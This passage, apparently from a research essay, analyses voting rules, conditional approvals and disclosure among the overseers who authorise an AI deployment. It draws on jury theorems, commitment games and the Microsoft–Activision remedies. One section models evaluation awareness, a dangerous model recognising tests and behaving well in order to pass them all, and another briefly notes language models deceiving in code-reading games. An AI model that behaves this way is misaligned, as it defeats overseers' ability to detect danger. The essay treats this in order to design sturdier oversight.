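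An overseer can vote honestly when the approval rule leads to the decision that the pooled evidence would support. If the rule is stricter or looser than the evidence warrants, some overseers will want to compensate through their votes.

### Condorcet's theorem and the case against unanimity

The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785 and is much older than pivotal reasoning, gives conditions under which several imperfect judges outperform one. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is right, and that each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability, greater than one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each overseer's test is right 80% of the time, a single overseer is wrong in 20% of cases, while the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases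 with three overseers, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven.

Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own information. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that this is not always rational, even when all the voters want the same outcome (recounted in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023). The institute with the failed test is an example, since it shares the other overseers' aims completely and votes against its own evidence because of them.

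*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applied this reasoning to juries. It found that strategic voting can undermine the protection that unanimous verdicts are often said to give innocent defendants, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise as the jury gets larger. A conviction corresponds to an approval, because both need everyone's consent, and an innocent defendant corresponds to a dangerous system.

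The table extends the worked example to larger panels of moderate overseers. Each cell gives the share of dangerous systems approved, followed by the share of safe systems blocked.

| Overseers | Unanimity, each follows its own test | Unanimity, in equilibrium | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% / 48.8% | 1.3% / 47.2% | 10.4% / 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% / 67.2% | 2.2% / 51.2% | 5.8% / 5.8% |
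| 9 | almost 0% / 86.6% | 2.8% / 53.6% | 2.0% / 2.0% |
| Extremely many | 0% / 100% | 3.6% / 56.3% | 0% / 0% |

When approval must be unanimous, a failed test is easier to dismiss on a larger panel. An overseer on a panel of nine can reason that its vote matters only if the other eight have approved, and in equilibrium it approves after 59% of its failed tests. At that size, unanimity approves more dangerous systems and blocks more safe ones than a majority vote does. With three overseers, it still approves far fewer dangerous systems than a majority vote. Any panel likely to review an AI deployment is small, so strategic voting should do only modest damage, and the main drawback of unanimity is the number of safe systems it blocks.

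The result also assumes that the overseers vote once, without talking to each other, and that they want the same thing and know it. Each overseer's evidence must have only two possible values, their errors must be independent, and anything short of unanimous approval must count as a refusal. Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions, often making unanimity look better.

### Second ballots and repeated applications

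Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, pointed out that when a real jury cannot agree, the result is a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the prosecution may try again. Jurors can also talk before they vote. An earlier working paper, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), identified conditions under which either feature makes it rational for jurors to vote as their evidence suggests. When they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

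Mistrials help because they change what a refusal means. Suppose the three overseers must be unanimous to approve or to refuse, and any split leads to a new round with fresh, independent tests. If the system fails the institute's test but the others want to approve, the institute can vote no and get more evidence instead of having to choose between approving the system and blocking it for good.

If the overseers are moderate and delay does no harm, following one's own test is then an equilibrium. In each round, a safe system has a 51.2% chance of three passes, which approve it, and a 0.8% chance of three fails, which refuse it. Otherwise it goes to another round. The panel therefore blocks 0.8 ÷ 52, or 1.5%, of safe systems and approves the same share of dangerous ones, after an average of just under two rounds. Part of that gain comes from running nearly twice as many tests. If a new round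 only repeats the old tests on the same model, it may well produce the same errors, in which case the advantage disappears. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, note two other limits to Coughlan's defence: jurors may have to vote repeatedly on the same proposal, and discussion pools their information fully only if their preferences are very similar.

Repeated votes also allow the applicant to learn from refusals. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) models a proposer who keeps revising a policy until enough voters accept it. All the voters want some change, but less than the proposer does, and each has private evidence about how much would be good. A developer that asks for a wide release, and then for a narrower one after a refusal, is in a similar position, provided every overseer wants some kind of release.

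Evdokimov finds that under some conditions a proposer does better when more votes are required. An extra required vote forces any fallback proposal to be more modest, so a voter who would have held out for the fallback may prefer to accept the ambitious version. The result depends on one voter having much more precise evidence than the rest and on the voters' preferences being moderately diverse, so it is a warning about a possible side effect of adding overseers and hardly a reason to want fewer.

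### How bad can the worst finding look?

Pass/fail results leave out how bad a failure was. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) instead gives each voter a score on a continuous scale. Suppose that a higher score means a safer system and that every overseer approves above the same cut-off. Under a k-of-n rule, the system is then approved when the k-th highest score is above the cut-off. The decision depends on the middle score under a two-out-of-three rule and on the lowest score under unanimity. A score selected by its rank is called an order statistic.

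If a panel must approve unanimously, its chance of a correct decision approaches 100% as it grows, provided that very low scores can be overwhelming evidence of danger. A safe system would almost never produce such scores, so the lowest score on the panel is very informative. If even the lowest possible score is only moderately more likely from a dangerous system than from a safe one, a sizeable chance of a wrong decision remains. Scoring errors that follow the normal distribution meet this condition, but those that follow the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape with heavier tails, do not. The worked example does not meet it either, because a fail never multiplies the odds of danger by more than four. Rules that require a fixed share of the votes, such as a majority, do not need this condition.

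Di Tillio and colleagues credit the underlying result to Duggan and Martinelli (2001) and conclude that unanimity is not generally an inferior rule. Unanimity puts all the weight on the lower tail of the evidence, meaning the worst results anyone might find.

For AI systems, that could be a point in its favour. Some tests look for a dangerous ability that a safe system lacks. Suppose three overseers run independent tests, each of which never fails a safe system but catches only half of the dangerous ones. Any fail is conclusive, so pivotal reasoning would not lead an overseer to ignore it. Unanimity approves one dangerous system in eight and blocks no safe ones. A two-out-of-three rule approves half of the dangerous systems, because it lets two overseers who found nothing outvote one who found proof. Unanimity works well when a fail demonstrates a dangerous ability, and badly when a fail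 is noisy evidence, such as a slightly poor score on a benchmark.

Di Tillio and colleagues also report, from a companion paper, that the bad outcome in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model depends on unstable equilibria. The worked example suggests how such an equilibrium could break down. If the evaluator starts approving slightly more often after a fail, its approval gives the other two less reassurance, so they stop approving after their own fails. Their approvals then give the evaluator more reassurance, and it moves towards always approving. The panel thus moves towards the arrangement in which one overseer always approves and the other two approve only after a pass. That arrangement is better for moderate overseers by their own standards, but it gives the public two working checks instead of three.

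### Letting an overseer object without blocking

Under unanimity, an overseer with a mildly worrying result must either consent or block the deployment. Bouton and colleagues propose majority rule with veto, under which each overseer can consent, dissent or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. Each overseer can still block the deployment, but can also report a bad result by dissenting, without vetoing.

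In the paper's example, three members share the same aims, weigh both errors equally and receive signals that are right two-thirds of the time. Under unanimity, they "make the right decision about 88% of the time", and under majority rule with veto they always do. The right decision here means the one the pooled signals support, which can still turn out badly. The 88% seems to compare accuracy under unanimity with accuracy under that ideal. Solving the example gives a decision that matches the truth 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% under majority rule with veto, and 65 is about 88% of 74.

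In the worked example, moderate overseers would consent after a pass and dissent after a fail, which produces the same decisions as a two-out-of-three rule. A veto makes sense only for a finding so serious that the overseer would refuse even if both other tests were passes. For a moderate overseer, the finding would have to multiply the odds of danger by more than about 5.3. An ordinary fail multiplies them by four, so a moderate overseer would dissent rather than veto. A strict overseer would veto after an ordinary fail, so for strict overseers the new rule works like unanimity.

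Some overseers may oppose a release whatever the evidence. They would veto it under either rule, so their presence doesn't make majority rule with veto any worse than unanimity. Bouton and colleagues argue that majority rule with veto is at least as good as unanimity for every member, whatever that member wants or knows. The argument applies when members have some aims in common, each needs the power to block, and they cannot share their evidence truthfully in time. These conditions fit joint authorisation quite well, since a government institute may be unable to show a company's board what its test was based on.

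However, the rule has another equilibrium in which members ignore the option to dissent and sometimes veto after any bad signal, which gives the same results as unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this the less credible prediction, but a panel that adopted the rule would still be wise to agree in advance on what kind of finding justifies a veto.

### Voting in the laboratory

People do vote against their own evidence when the voting rule gives them a reason to. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a task modelled on a jury's. Each group needed either a majority or unanimity to convict, and some could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and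 Pesendorfer had predicted.

The group results fitted the theory less well. Wrongful convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the main claim of *Convicting the Innocent*. This should not be very surprising for small groups, since three strategic overseers in the worked example also approve fewer dangerous systems under unanimity (1.3%) than under a two-out-of-three rule (10.4%).

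Çelebi and Penczynski (2023), in *Strategic thinking in jury decisions*, used messages between teammates to study how participants thought about a unanimous vote. They found that a jury's performance also depends on how strategically its members reason, which in turn depends on how complex the task is. Their analysis used a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The worked example shows why the number of steps could matter so much. Among panels whose overseers all take zero, one or two steps, the one-step panel is the most dangerous, because each overseer assumes that the others follow their tests and so approves everything. Overseers who take no steps follow their own tests. Those who take two steps expect the others to approve everything, so they go back to following their own tests.

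In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared two voting rules, unanimity and majority with veto. Majority with veto did better, as the theory predicts, and the strategic model described participants' behaviour fairly well. By varying how they presented the choice, they also studied what happens when some members are less sophisticated.

These experiments support the basic mechanism, but they are probably a poor guide to how often a real overseer would approve after a failed test. Laboratory participants know exactly how accurate each signal is and face no public inquiry if the group gets it wrong. An institute that approved a dangerous model despite its own failed test would struggle to defend its decision by arguing that its vote only mattered if the others had approved. Fear of blame might therefore make overseers follow their own evidence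 more than they would in theory.

### Overseers with unequal evidence

The worked example gives every overseer an equally good test. If one overseer's evidence is much better, the others may do best to follow that overseer. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, and the evaluator's test is right 95% of the time while the other two overseers' tests are still right 80% of the time. A majority vote is wrong in 5.6% of cases, and the evaluator alone is wrong in 5%. But if the evaluator's test is right 90% of the time, the evaluator alone is wrong in 10% of cases and the majority in 7.2%, so the other two should keep voting on their own results.

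Dhillon and colleagues study this trade-off in a system where voters may hand their votes to someone else. Delegating to a better-informed voter gives good evidence more weight but discards what the delegating voter knew. They prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best without it, though delegation also creates bad equilibria in which a few people collect too many votes. They cite an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which participants delegated more than they should have.

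A board committee cannot formally delegate its vote to an evaluator, but it can get the same effect by approving whatever the evaluator approves. That may be sensible when the evaluator is much better informed, but anyone counting signatures should count the committee's and the evaluator's as one when the committee does this.

### Three approvals based on one test

The calculations so far assume that the overseers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three rely on a single test that the developer runs. The test is still right 80% of the time, but the overseers now get the same result, so if one is wrong, they all are.

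All three overseers approve the 100 of 500 dangerous systems that pass and refuse the 100 of 500 safe systems that fail. The panel therefore approves 20% of dangerous systems and blocks 20% of safe ones, whether it requires one, two or three approvals. After three approvals, the probability that a system is dangerous is 20%, the same as after one. Someone who mistook the approvals for independent results would calculate 1.5%.

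Partial overlap between the tests also weakens the evidence considerably. If the three tests share a single result half the time and are otherwise independent, the risk after three passes is 13.7%. A strict overseer should stop relying on three passes once the tests share a result in more than about 31% of cases.

Shared evidence is especially misleading for an overseer who reasons about being pivotal. Suppose the board committee and the evaluator both rely on the developer's test, which passes, while the institute runs its own, which fails. The institute treats the other two approvals as separate passes and puts the risk at 20%. But there has been only one pass and one fail, so the risk is 50%, and a moderate overseer should refuse. An overseer needs to know what other approvals were based on before it lets them outweigh its own result.

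The evaluators now working inside AI companies will have to guard against this, because some of their evidence, such as transcripts of earlier test runs, comes from the developer. An outside evaluator can still interpret such material differently, and may well notice what employees missed. But if the original test never triggered the dangerous behaviour, no reader of the transcripts will find it there. (An applicant may also choose which evidence to show, a problem that a later section takes up.)

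Separate tests can also share an error that comes from the model itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A dangerous model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them will pass those of the board committee, the evaluator and the institute, even if the three designed their tests independently.

Suppose some share of dangerous systems can do this, and the tests work as before on the rest. The table shows how much danger remains after two sets of results.

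| Dangerous systems that recognise all three tests | Risk after three passes | Risk after two passes and one fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 17.3% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 28.7% | 16.7% |

Once the share is above about 11%, three passes are more worrying than two passes and a fail, because the fail suggests that the model was not putting on good behaviour for the testers. At 20%, a moderate overseer who saw all the results should approve a system that failed one test and refuse a system that passed all three. These results assume that a model recognises either every test or none, but real models may recognise only some. Even so, passing every test is weak evidence of safety if overseers cannot rule out that the model knew it was being tested.

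The same idea appears in an old Talmudic rule under which a court that votes unanimously to convict must acquit the defendant. *When Consensus Acquits* interprets the rule as a safeguard against courts that are not free, since judges under outside pressure will tend to agree. The rule applies only to convictions because the pressure on courts is towards conviction. Pressure on the overseers of an AI system would often be towards approval, particularly for a board committee whose company wants the revenue. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2024) find that when committee members are known to lean towards one option, the best mechanism of any kind is still a vote, although the best way to count the votes depends on the bias.

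When a record looks suspiciously clean, it is better to look for evidence whose errors have a different source than to ban every AI system with three approvals. Nobody would want such a ban, and a developer could defeat it by arranging for one overseer to object. Useful evidence might come from studying the model's internal workings or from records of how it behaves in limited real use, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. Adding one overseer with that kind of evidence could be more informative than adding two who run the same sort of test.

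## Conditional approvals and what happens when they depend on each other

The overseers in the worked example have so far answered yes or no, but many real approvals are conditional, meaning they take effect only if a stated condition holds. "Yes, but only for vetted hospitals" restricts the deployment. "Yes, if fewer than 2% of attacks succeed in the final test" depends on evidence that does not exist yet. "Yes, if the government institute agrees" depends on another overseer's consent.

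A restriction on the deployment changes what the overseers are approving. Suppose the three tests produced two passes and one fail, which leaves the risk at 20%, above a strict overseer's limit of 10%. The developer offers to release the system only to vetted customers and to filter dangerous requests. Together, these measures would prevent the harm from three out of four dangerous systems, so the risk would fall to 5% and the strict overseer could approve. A staged release also limits damage, because a mistake affects only a small group of users at first.

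The 5% figure assumes that the developer keeps its promise. If the safeguards stay in place only with probability r, the risk is

5% × r + 20% × (1 − r),

which is within the strict overseer's limit only if r is at least two-thirds. Two overseers can therefore agree about the danger and about the safeguard, and still reach opposite decisions because only one of them trusts the developer to comply.

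### Thresholds set before the results are in

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes that stakeholders agree on metrics and binding thresholds before development begins, and that nobody may deploy the finished system unless it meets them. For example, stakeholders might accept a system for filtering job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough. The paper suggests choosing the metrics by multi-winner voting, in which a group picks a fixed number of options from a longer list, and setting a threshold at the median of the stakeholders' proposals. Choosing both together with some guarantee of fairness remains an open problem.

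Overseers gain nothing by exaggerating their thresholds if the median is used. Suppose the board committee would tolerate successful attacks in 5% of attempts, the evaluator in 2% and the institute in 1%. If the committee claims it would tolerate 50%, the average rises from 2.7% to 17.7%, but the median stays at 2%. However, using the median also means that the strictest overseer can be overruled. With a veto, the institute could refuse a system whose attack success rate is between 1% and 2%. If all three must approve, the lowest threshold applies.

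Agreeing on a threshold in advance also removes the reason for strategic voting. If moderate overseers had agreed beforehand that two passes out of three were enough, nobody would vote after the results came in. They would only have to report their results honestly, and they would have no reason to lie because the rule already gives them the decision they want.

People may still disagree about whether a system has met its threshold. According to *AI of the People*, settling this will sometimes take a second collective decision. Suppose the limit is a 2% attack success rate and 8 out of 500 attacks succeed. The measured rate is 1.6%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.8% and 3.1%. The overseers should say in advance whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the top of that range. They should also say who decides whether the threshold has been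 met, because a developer that judges its own results has nearly the power to approve its own release.

A threshold can also turn out to be the wrong one after it has been set. For example, three passes are less reassuring if somebody later discovers that the model can tell when it is being tested. Overseers probably need a right to reopen the question when they learn something like this, even though that right makes the threshold less binding and gives the developer less certainty.

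### Three approvals that wait for each other

Making consent conditional on other overseers' consent is most useful when overseers cannot show one another their evidence. Three strict overseers whose tests all passed would each refuse if they saw only their own results, because each would estimate the risk at 20%, although the risk given their combined results is 1.5%.

Suppose each overseer instead says, "Yes, if my test was a pass and the other two also approve." The approvals can then take effect only together, so each overseer knows its own will count only if all three tests were passes. These conditional approvals can clear the 260 applications with three passes and no others.

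Under unanimity, an overseer that votes as if its vote were decisive gets the same result with a plain yes as with a conditional one. Writing the condition down removes the need for this reasoning and also protects the overseer under other voting rules. Under a two-out-of-three rule, for example, a strict overseer's plain yes could help approve a system with two passes and one fail, while a conditional yes would have no effect.

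The wording of a conditional approval affects how much risk it lets through. Suppose the overseers settle for "my test was a pass and at least one of the others approves". For one overseer, 420 of the 1,000 applications would meet this condition. Their average risk of 8.6% looks acceptable, but the risk is 20% among the 160 that include a failed test. A strict overseer should insist that both of the others approve.

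The three offers work like simultaneous equations. Let B, E and G stand for the decisions of the board committee, the evaluator and the government institute, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If all three tests were passes, the offers become:

B = E × G, E = B × G, G = B × E.

These equations have two solutions, one in which everyone approves and one in which nobody does. Any other combination contradicts at least one offer. For example, if the committee and the evaluator approve while the institute refuses, the committee has approved even though its condition is not met.

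Both solutions fit everything the overseers said, so their offers alone do not determine whether the deployment goes ahead. If the clerk starts with no approvals and adds each one only when its condition holds, none will ever be added. A clerk who instead provisionally counts all three approvals, and strikes out any whose condition fails, will strike out none, and the deployment goes ahead. If the institute's test result was a fail, this second method removes the institute's approval first and then the other two, which depended on it. The authorisation rule must specify which method the clerk has to use, preferably before anyone makes an offer.

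Some combinations of conditional offers have no consistent outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If each says "I go if you go", they can both go or both stay at home. If one says "I go if you go" and the other says "I go only if you don't", nothing they do fits both statements. Bastianello and Ismail treat the second case as a disagreement, and the first as well unless one of the consistent outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the others. In their basic model, a disagreement gives every player the worst payoff in the game.

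For an AI deployment, the natural result of a disagreement is refusal. The exception is harder to apply, because the clerk would have to know that all three overseers are better off with approval, which depends on test results they are keeping private. A harsh penalty for disagreement doesn't necessarily lead to good offers either. With four or more players, such a penalty can sustain any outcome, since a player who changes an offer alone may only cause another disagreement.

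### When no offer mentions a test

As an invented example, suppose each overseer makes a small change to its offer, shortening it to "Yes, if the other two approve." An overseer may do this because it assumes the others are doing the checking, or because it does not want to be the one that blocks the release.

The same equations now apply to every system, whatever the tests found. The striking-out method approves all 1,000 applications, including the 260 systems that failed all three tests, 256 of which are dangerous. Every overseer has kept its word and can point to two other approvals.

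Dropping a test from an offer has the same effect as approving regardless of the test's result. One careless offer does limited harm because the other two overseers still rely on their tests, but with two, the whole panel depends on a single test. Starting from no approvals would prevent the careless releases, but it would also block the 260 that deserved approval.

A better safeguard is to count an offer only if it rests on the overseer's own evidence. The overseers could also make their approvals conditional on test results instead of each other's consent. "Yes, if all three tests were passed" is not circular, since a test result does not depend on who approves, and this condition always gives a single answer. But the overseers would have to disclose their results to one another or to somebody they all trust. An institute with classified evidence might prefer an offer conditional on the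 others' consent because it reveals less.

### Theories of conditional commitment

Game theorists have mostly studied circular promises through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they defect together. But each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, so rational players who decide separately will both defect.

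In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his programs, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the remaining copy would then defect. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium. But the programs have to match character for character, so two institutions that wrote equally cooperative rules in different words would fail to cooperate.

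*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) replaces the programs with more general commitment devices, which could represent legal contracts and are designed to avoid circular cases. According to the working-paper version, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, two players can then reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. This result is encouraging for conditional promises, but it doesn't establish which of the many possible outcomes the players will choose.

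Overseers also have private evidence, which the basic prisoner's dilemma leaves out. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, as long as the outcome gives nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, players can also make disclosure conditional. For instance, an evaluator might agree to show the institute its transcripts only if the institute shows its own. The paper has examples in which conditional disclosure allows an efficient outcome that players could not reach with unconditional disclosure alone.

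### Choosing the largest set of promises

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) turned the theory into a procedure that governments could use. The idea came from the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which US states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough states have joined to decide the election. Under the climate procedure, each country passes a law stating how much it will cut emissions for each level of cuts by other countries. A calculation then finds the largest set of cuts that fits all the laws, and each country must make at least its share.

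In one example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight if the world total reaches 30. The largest cuts consistent with all four offers are 10, 8, 8 and 8, a total of 34. The countries would also keep their promises by doing nothing, so the procedure has to specify the largest set. The calculation always has an answer provided that no country offers less when others do more, a requirement that an offer like "I go only if you don't" breaks.

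Conditional approvals can work without any country signing a treaty. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the related point that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint, unconditional one. It adds that conditional commitments are typically harder to construct, probably because they bind a party to more complicated behaviour.

The same method could set the size of a staged release. Let stage 0 mean no release, stage 1 vetted testers, stage 2 paying customers and stage 3 the general public, and suppose the release goes only as far as the most cautious overseer allows. The overseers make these offers:

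- The board committee accepts whatever stage the more cautious of the other two accepts.
- The evaluator accepts stage 2 if both of the others accept at least stage 2, and otherwise stage 1.
- The institute accepts stage 3 if both of the others accept at least stage 2, and otherwise stage 1.

The clerk starts with everyone at stage 3 and lowers any figure that goes beyond an offer. The committee and the evaluator end up at stage 2 and the institute at stage 3, so paying customers get access. A clerk who started from no release would stop at stage 1.

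Each country gains when others cut emissions more, so it makes sense to look for the largest set there. But an overseer gains from another's approval only by learning from it, which is possible only if the approval is based on evidence.

The procedure can overshoot even in climate policy. In a simple simulated game, Heitzig and colleagues found that learning agents sometimes agreed to larger emissions cuts than were best for them, so the researchers tried a variant that ranks the offers by priority. The agents did significantly better than without negotiations, but they did not reach the equilibria that the theory predicts. The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm was too weak. A fuller model of the climate and the economy gave mixed results, which they chose not to use as evidence. All the simulations assumed that countries would comply.

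### Institutions that read each other's rules

Heitzig and colleagues' approach requires a central calculation to pick one outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that institutions can sometimes do without such a calculation if they can read each other's decision rules. In their model, each institution is a program that searches for a mathematical proof of what the other will do.

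Two overseers that both follow the rule "refuse unless I can prove that the other will approve" will both approve, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. This is surprising because each seems to need a proof that the other has a proof that the first has a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues put an equivalent question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% expected the search to fail.

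The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a reasoner can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, the reasoner can also prove the claim itself. "Both overseers will approve" is such a claim, because each overseer can see by reading both rules that a proof of it would trigger them.

The argument avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If anyone verifies this sentence, both overseers will approve." Suppose somebody verifies it. The overseers can follow the same verification and conclude that both will approve, so their rules lead them to approve. This shows that the sentence is true. Showing that it is true amounts to verifying it, so both overseers approve.

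Overseers do worse with a more generous rule. If each follows the rule "approve unless I can prove that the other will refuse", both refuse, because the claim that both will refuse is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move towards the stricter rule.

Earlier work left open what happens when one overseer follows a strict rule and the other a generous one. Duclaux and colleagues have now settled this for a particular system of proof and checked the argument with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Swapping "approve" and "refuse" turns each rule into the other, so the two overseers must make opposite decisions. The strict overseer never approves unless the other does, so it is the one that refuses. If the deployment needs both approvals, it does not go ahead.

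Critch and colleagues sketch a "cooperative affidavit" for human institutions, which do not search for formal proofs. Representatives of two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff. They then sign a statement that each will cooperate once it knows the other will, and that both will therefore cooperate. The document enforces nothing, so it works only if the inspections really show that both institutions follow such a rule. In the model, the institutions can be somewhat unreliable. If each cooperates 90% of the time once it has proof that the other will do so at least as often, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

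Two overseers that each follow the rule "refuse unless I can prove that the other will approve" will both approve, so neither is left waiting for the other. But they will approve even a system that failed both their tests, because the rule doesn't depend on the test results. If they add "and my own test was a pass", neither can prove that the other will approve just by reading its rule. The institute may know that the evaluator approves only after a pass, but it cannot prove that the evaluator will approve without knowing the result.

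Being able to read another party's rule does not guarantee that party's good faith, either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that could read each other's code, and their strategies included deception as well as cooperation.

### Microsoft and Activision

Competition authorities often attach conditions to their approvals, and sometimes two authorities judge the same conditions differently. In 2023 Microsoft was trying to buy Activision Blizzard, which publishes the Call of Duty games. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could each stop the deal in its current form, and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued to block it.

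By the time they decided, both European authorities were worried that Microsoft might keep Activision's games off rival cloud gaming services, which let players stream games from a distant server. Neither objected over consoles. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the CMA had dropped that concern in March. The Commission reasoned that Microsoft would want to keep selling to owners of Sony's PlayStation, who outnumbered Xbox buyers four to one in the European Economic Area.

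Microsoft offered the two authorities similar remedies, according to another law firm, Bird & Bird. The Commission accepted them on 15 May (European Commission, *Mergers*, 2023). For ten years, European consumers would have a free licence to use any cloud service to stream the Activision PC and console games they owned, and the services would have a matching licence. The clearance was conditional on full compliance, which an independent trustee would monitor under the Commission's supervision. Activision had not previously licensed its games to streaming services, so the Commission considered the licences an improvement on the existing market.

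The CMA had refused approval on 26 April. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, it thought its ability to monitor the licences, let alone enforce them, would be limited, and that their ten-year term was too short. Macfarlanes adds that the licences did not cover every business model or future competitor. After the Commission's decision, the CMA replied that the licences would replace an open market with one "subject to ongoing regulation", as quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *The European Commission has cleared Microsoft’s acquisition of Activision Blizzard*.

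Microsoft won the CMA's approval by changing the deal, not by offering better assurances. The CMA considered whether changed circumstances or special reasons justified a different remedy for the original deal, and kept its prohibition. In October it cleared a new version in which an independent publisher, Ubisoft, took over the cloud distribution of Activision's games. Martin Coleman, who chaired the panel on the original deal, said in the CMA's announcement that the British, European and American authorities had fully agreed about the problem but differed over how to solve it.

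Sharing more evidence would probably not have produced agreement, since the CMA had already consulted the other authorities. The dispute was largely about whether Microsoft's promise would work for ten years, much like the disagreement over r in the safeguards example. Transferring the rights made that question less important, because Microsoft could not withhold rights it no longer controlled. An AI developer could make a similar change by leaving a dangerous tool out of a product instead of promising to supervise its use.

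### Checking a condition after the release

Overseers can check once, before deployment, whether a system meets a test threshold, but someone has to keep monitoring afterwards whether a company honours a promise to vet customers or filter requests. The Commission assigned this monitoring to a trustee. The evaluators now working inside AI companies are the closest equivalent, although OpenAI has not yet given its assessors this job.

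Whether a conditional approval makes sense can depend on monitoring. Suppose a strict overseer thinks the developer has only a 50% chance of maintaining its safeguards. The risk is 12.5%, and the overseer should refuse. If a monitor would catch and correct two out of three lapses before they caused harm, the safeguards would hold about 83% of the time. The risk would fall to 7.5%, and the overseer could approve.

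The overseers also have to specify in the approval what happens if the condition fails. The approval can lapse automatically, so that the developer must stop the deployment until it gets a new one. Or the overseers can have the right to reopen the decision, with the deployment continuing until they act. Automatic lapse is safer when the overseers are slow, but a trivial breach could shut down a system that people depend on. Neither arrangement gives much protection when the condition has to hold after the developer has published the weights.

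Approvals that depend on each other can also lapse together. If the institute withdraws its consent, the conditions set by the board committee and the evaluator are no longer met, and all three approvals lapse. That is the right result if the institute has found that its pass was a mistake, because strict overseers need all three passes. It makes less sense if the institute has merely lost its funding, so the offers should list the reasons for withdrawal that count.

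A staged offer allows a smaller step back. In the earlier example, paying customers had access at stage 2. If the evaluator discovers a problem and will accept only stage 1, the institute's offer drops to stage 1, and then the committee's does too. Paying customers lose access, but the vetted testers can keep working while the developer fixes the problem.

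## What partial disclosure by the applicant does to a decision

In the worked example, every overseer runs its own test, but real overseers get much of their evidence from the applicant, which knows more about the system than they do and wants it approved. Partial disclosure means giving an overseer only some of the relevant evidence, which an applicant can do without lying.

An applicant can withhold a document, and the overseer may never learn that it exists. It can redact the document, which leaves a visible gap that the overseer can ask about. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for instance, has the words "Appendix redacted" where a title would normally be. An applicant can also summarise, giving a conclusion without the details behind it, or choose which tests to run so that unfavourable evidence is never produced. An overseer with the power to demand every document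 could overcome withholding, redacting and summarising, but it could not obtain results from tests that were never run.

### Why an applicant might disclose everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that hiding bad results can be pointless. Their argument, known as unravelling, requires evidence that overseers can verify, so that an applicant can hide a result but cannot fake one. Suppose the developer has run all three of the example's tests. The overseers have run none, but they know the results exist. They will allow a wider release if they think the risk is lower.

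If no developer published its results, the overseers would estimate each application's risk at 50%. A developer with three passes publishes because that lowers the estimate to 1.5%. The remaining 740 applications then have an average risk of 67%, so developers with two passes publish to lower their estimate to 20%. That leaves 500 applications with an average risk of about 90%, so developers with one pass publish to lower theirs to 80%. Only developers with three fails stay silent, so the overseers can infer that any silent developer has three fails.

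Developers will disclose their results without a legal requirement if overseers treat a missing result as a bad one, because each developer wants to avoid being mistaken for one with worse results. But this unravelling stops early if the overseers would approve the deployment without seeing more, because the developer then gains nothing by disclosing more.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

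Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors often cannot tell whether a company's manager has any news to hide. Overseers have the same difficulty telling whether a developer has run a particular test.

Suppose a moderate evaluator has run its own test, which 500 of the 1,000 systems passed, leaving a risk of 20%. Some developers have also run a second, equally accurate test. They disclose a pass because it would lower the risk to 5.9%, but say nothing about a fail because it would raise the risk to 50% and lead to a refusal. Developers that never ran the second test also say nothing.

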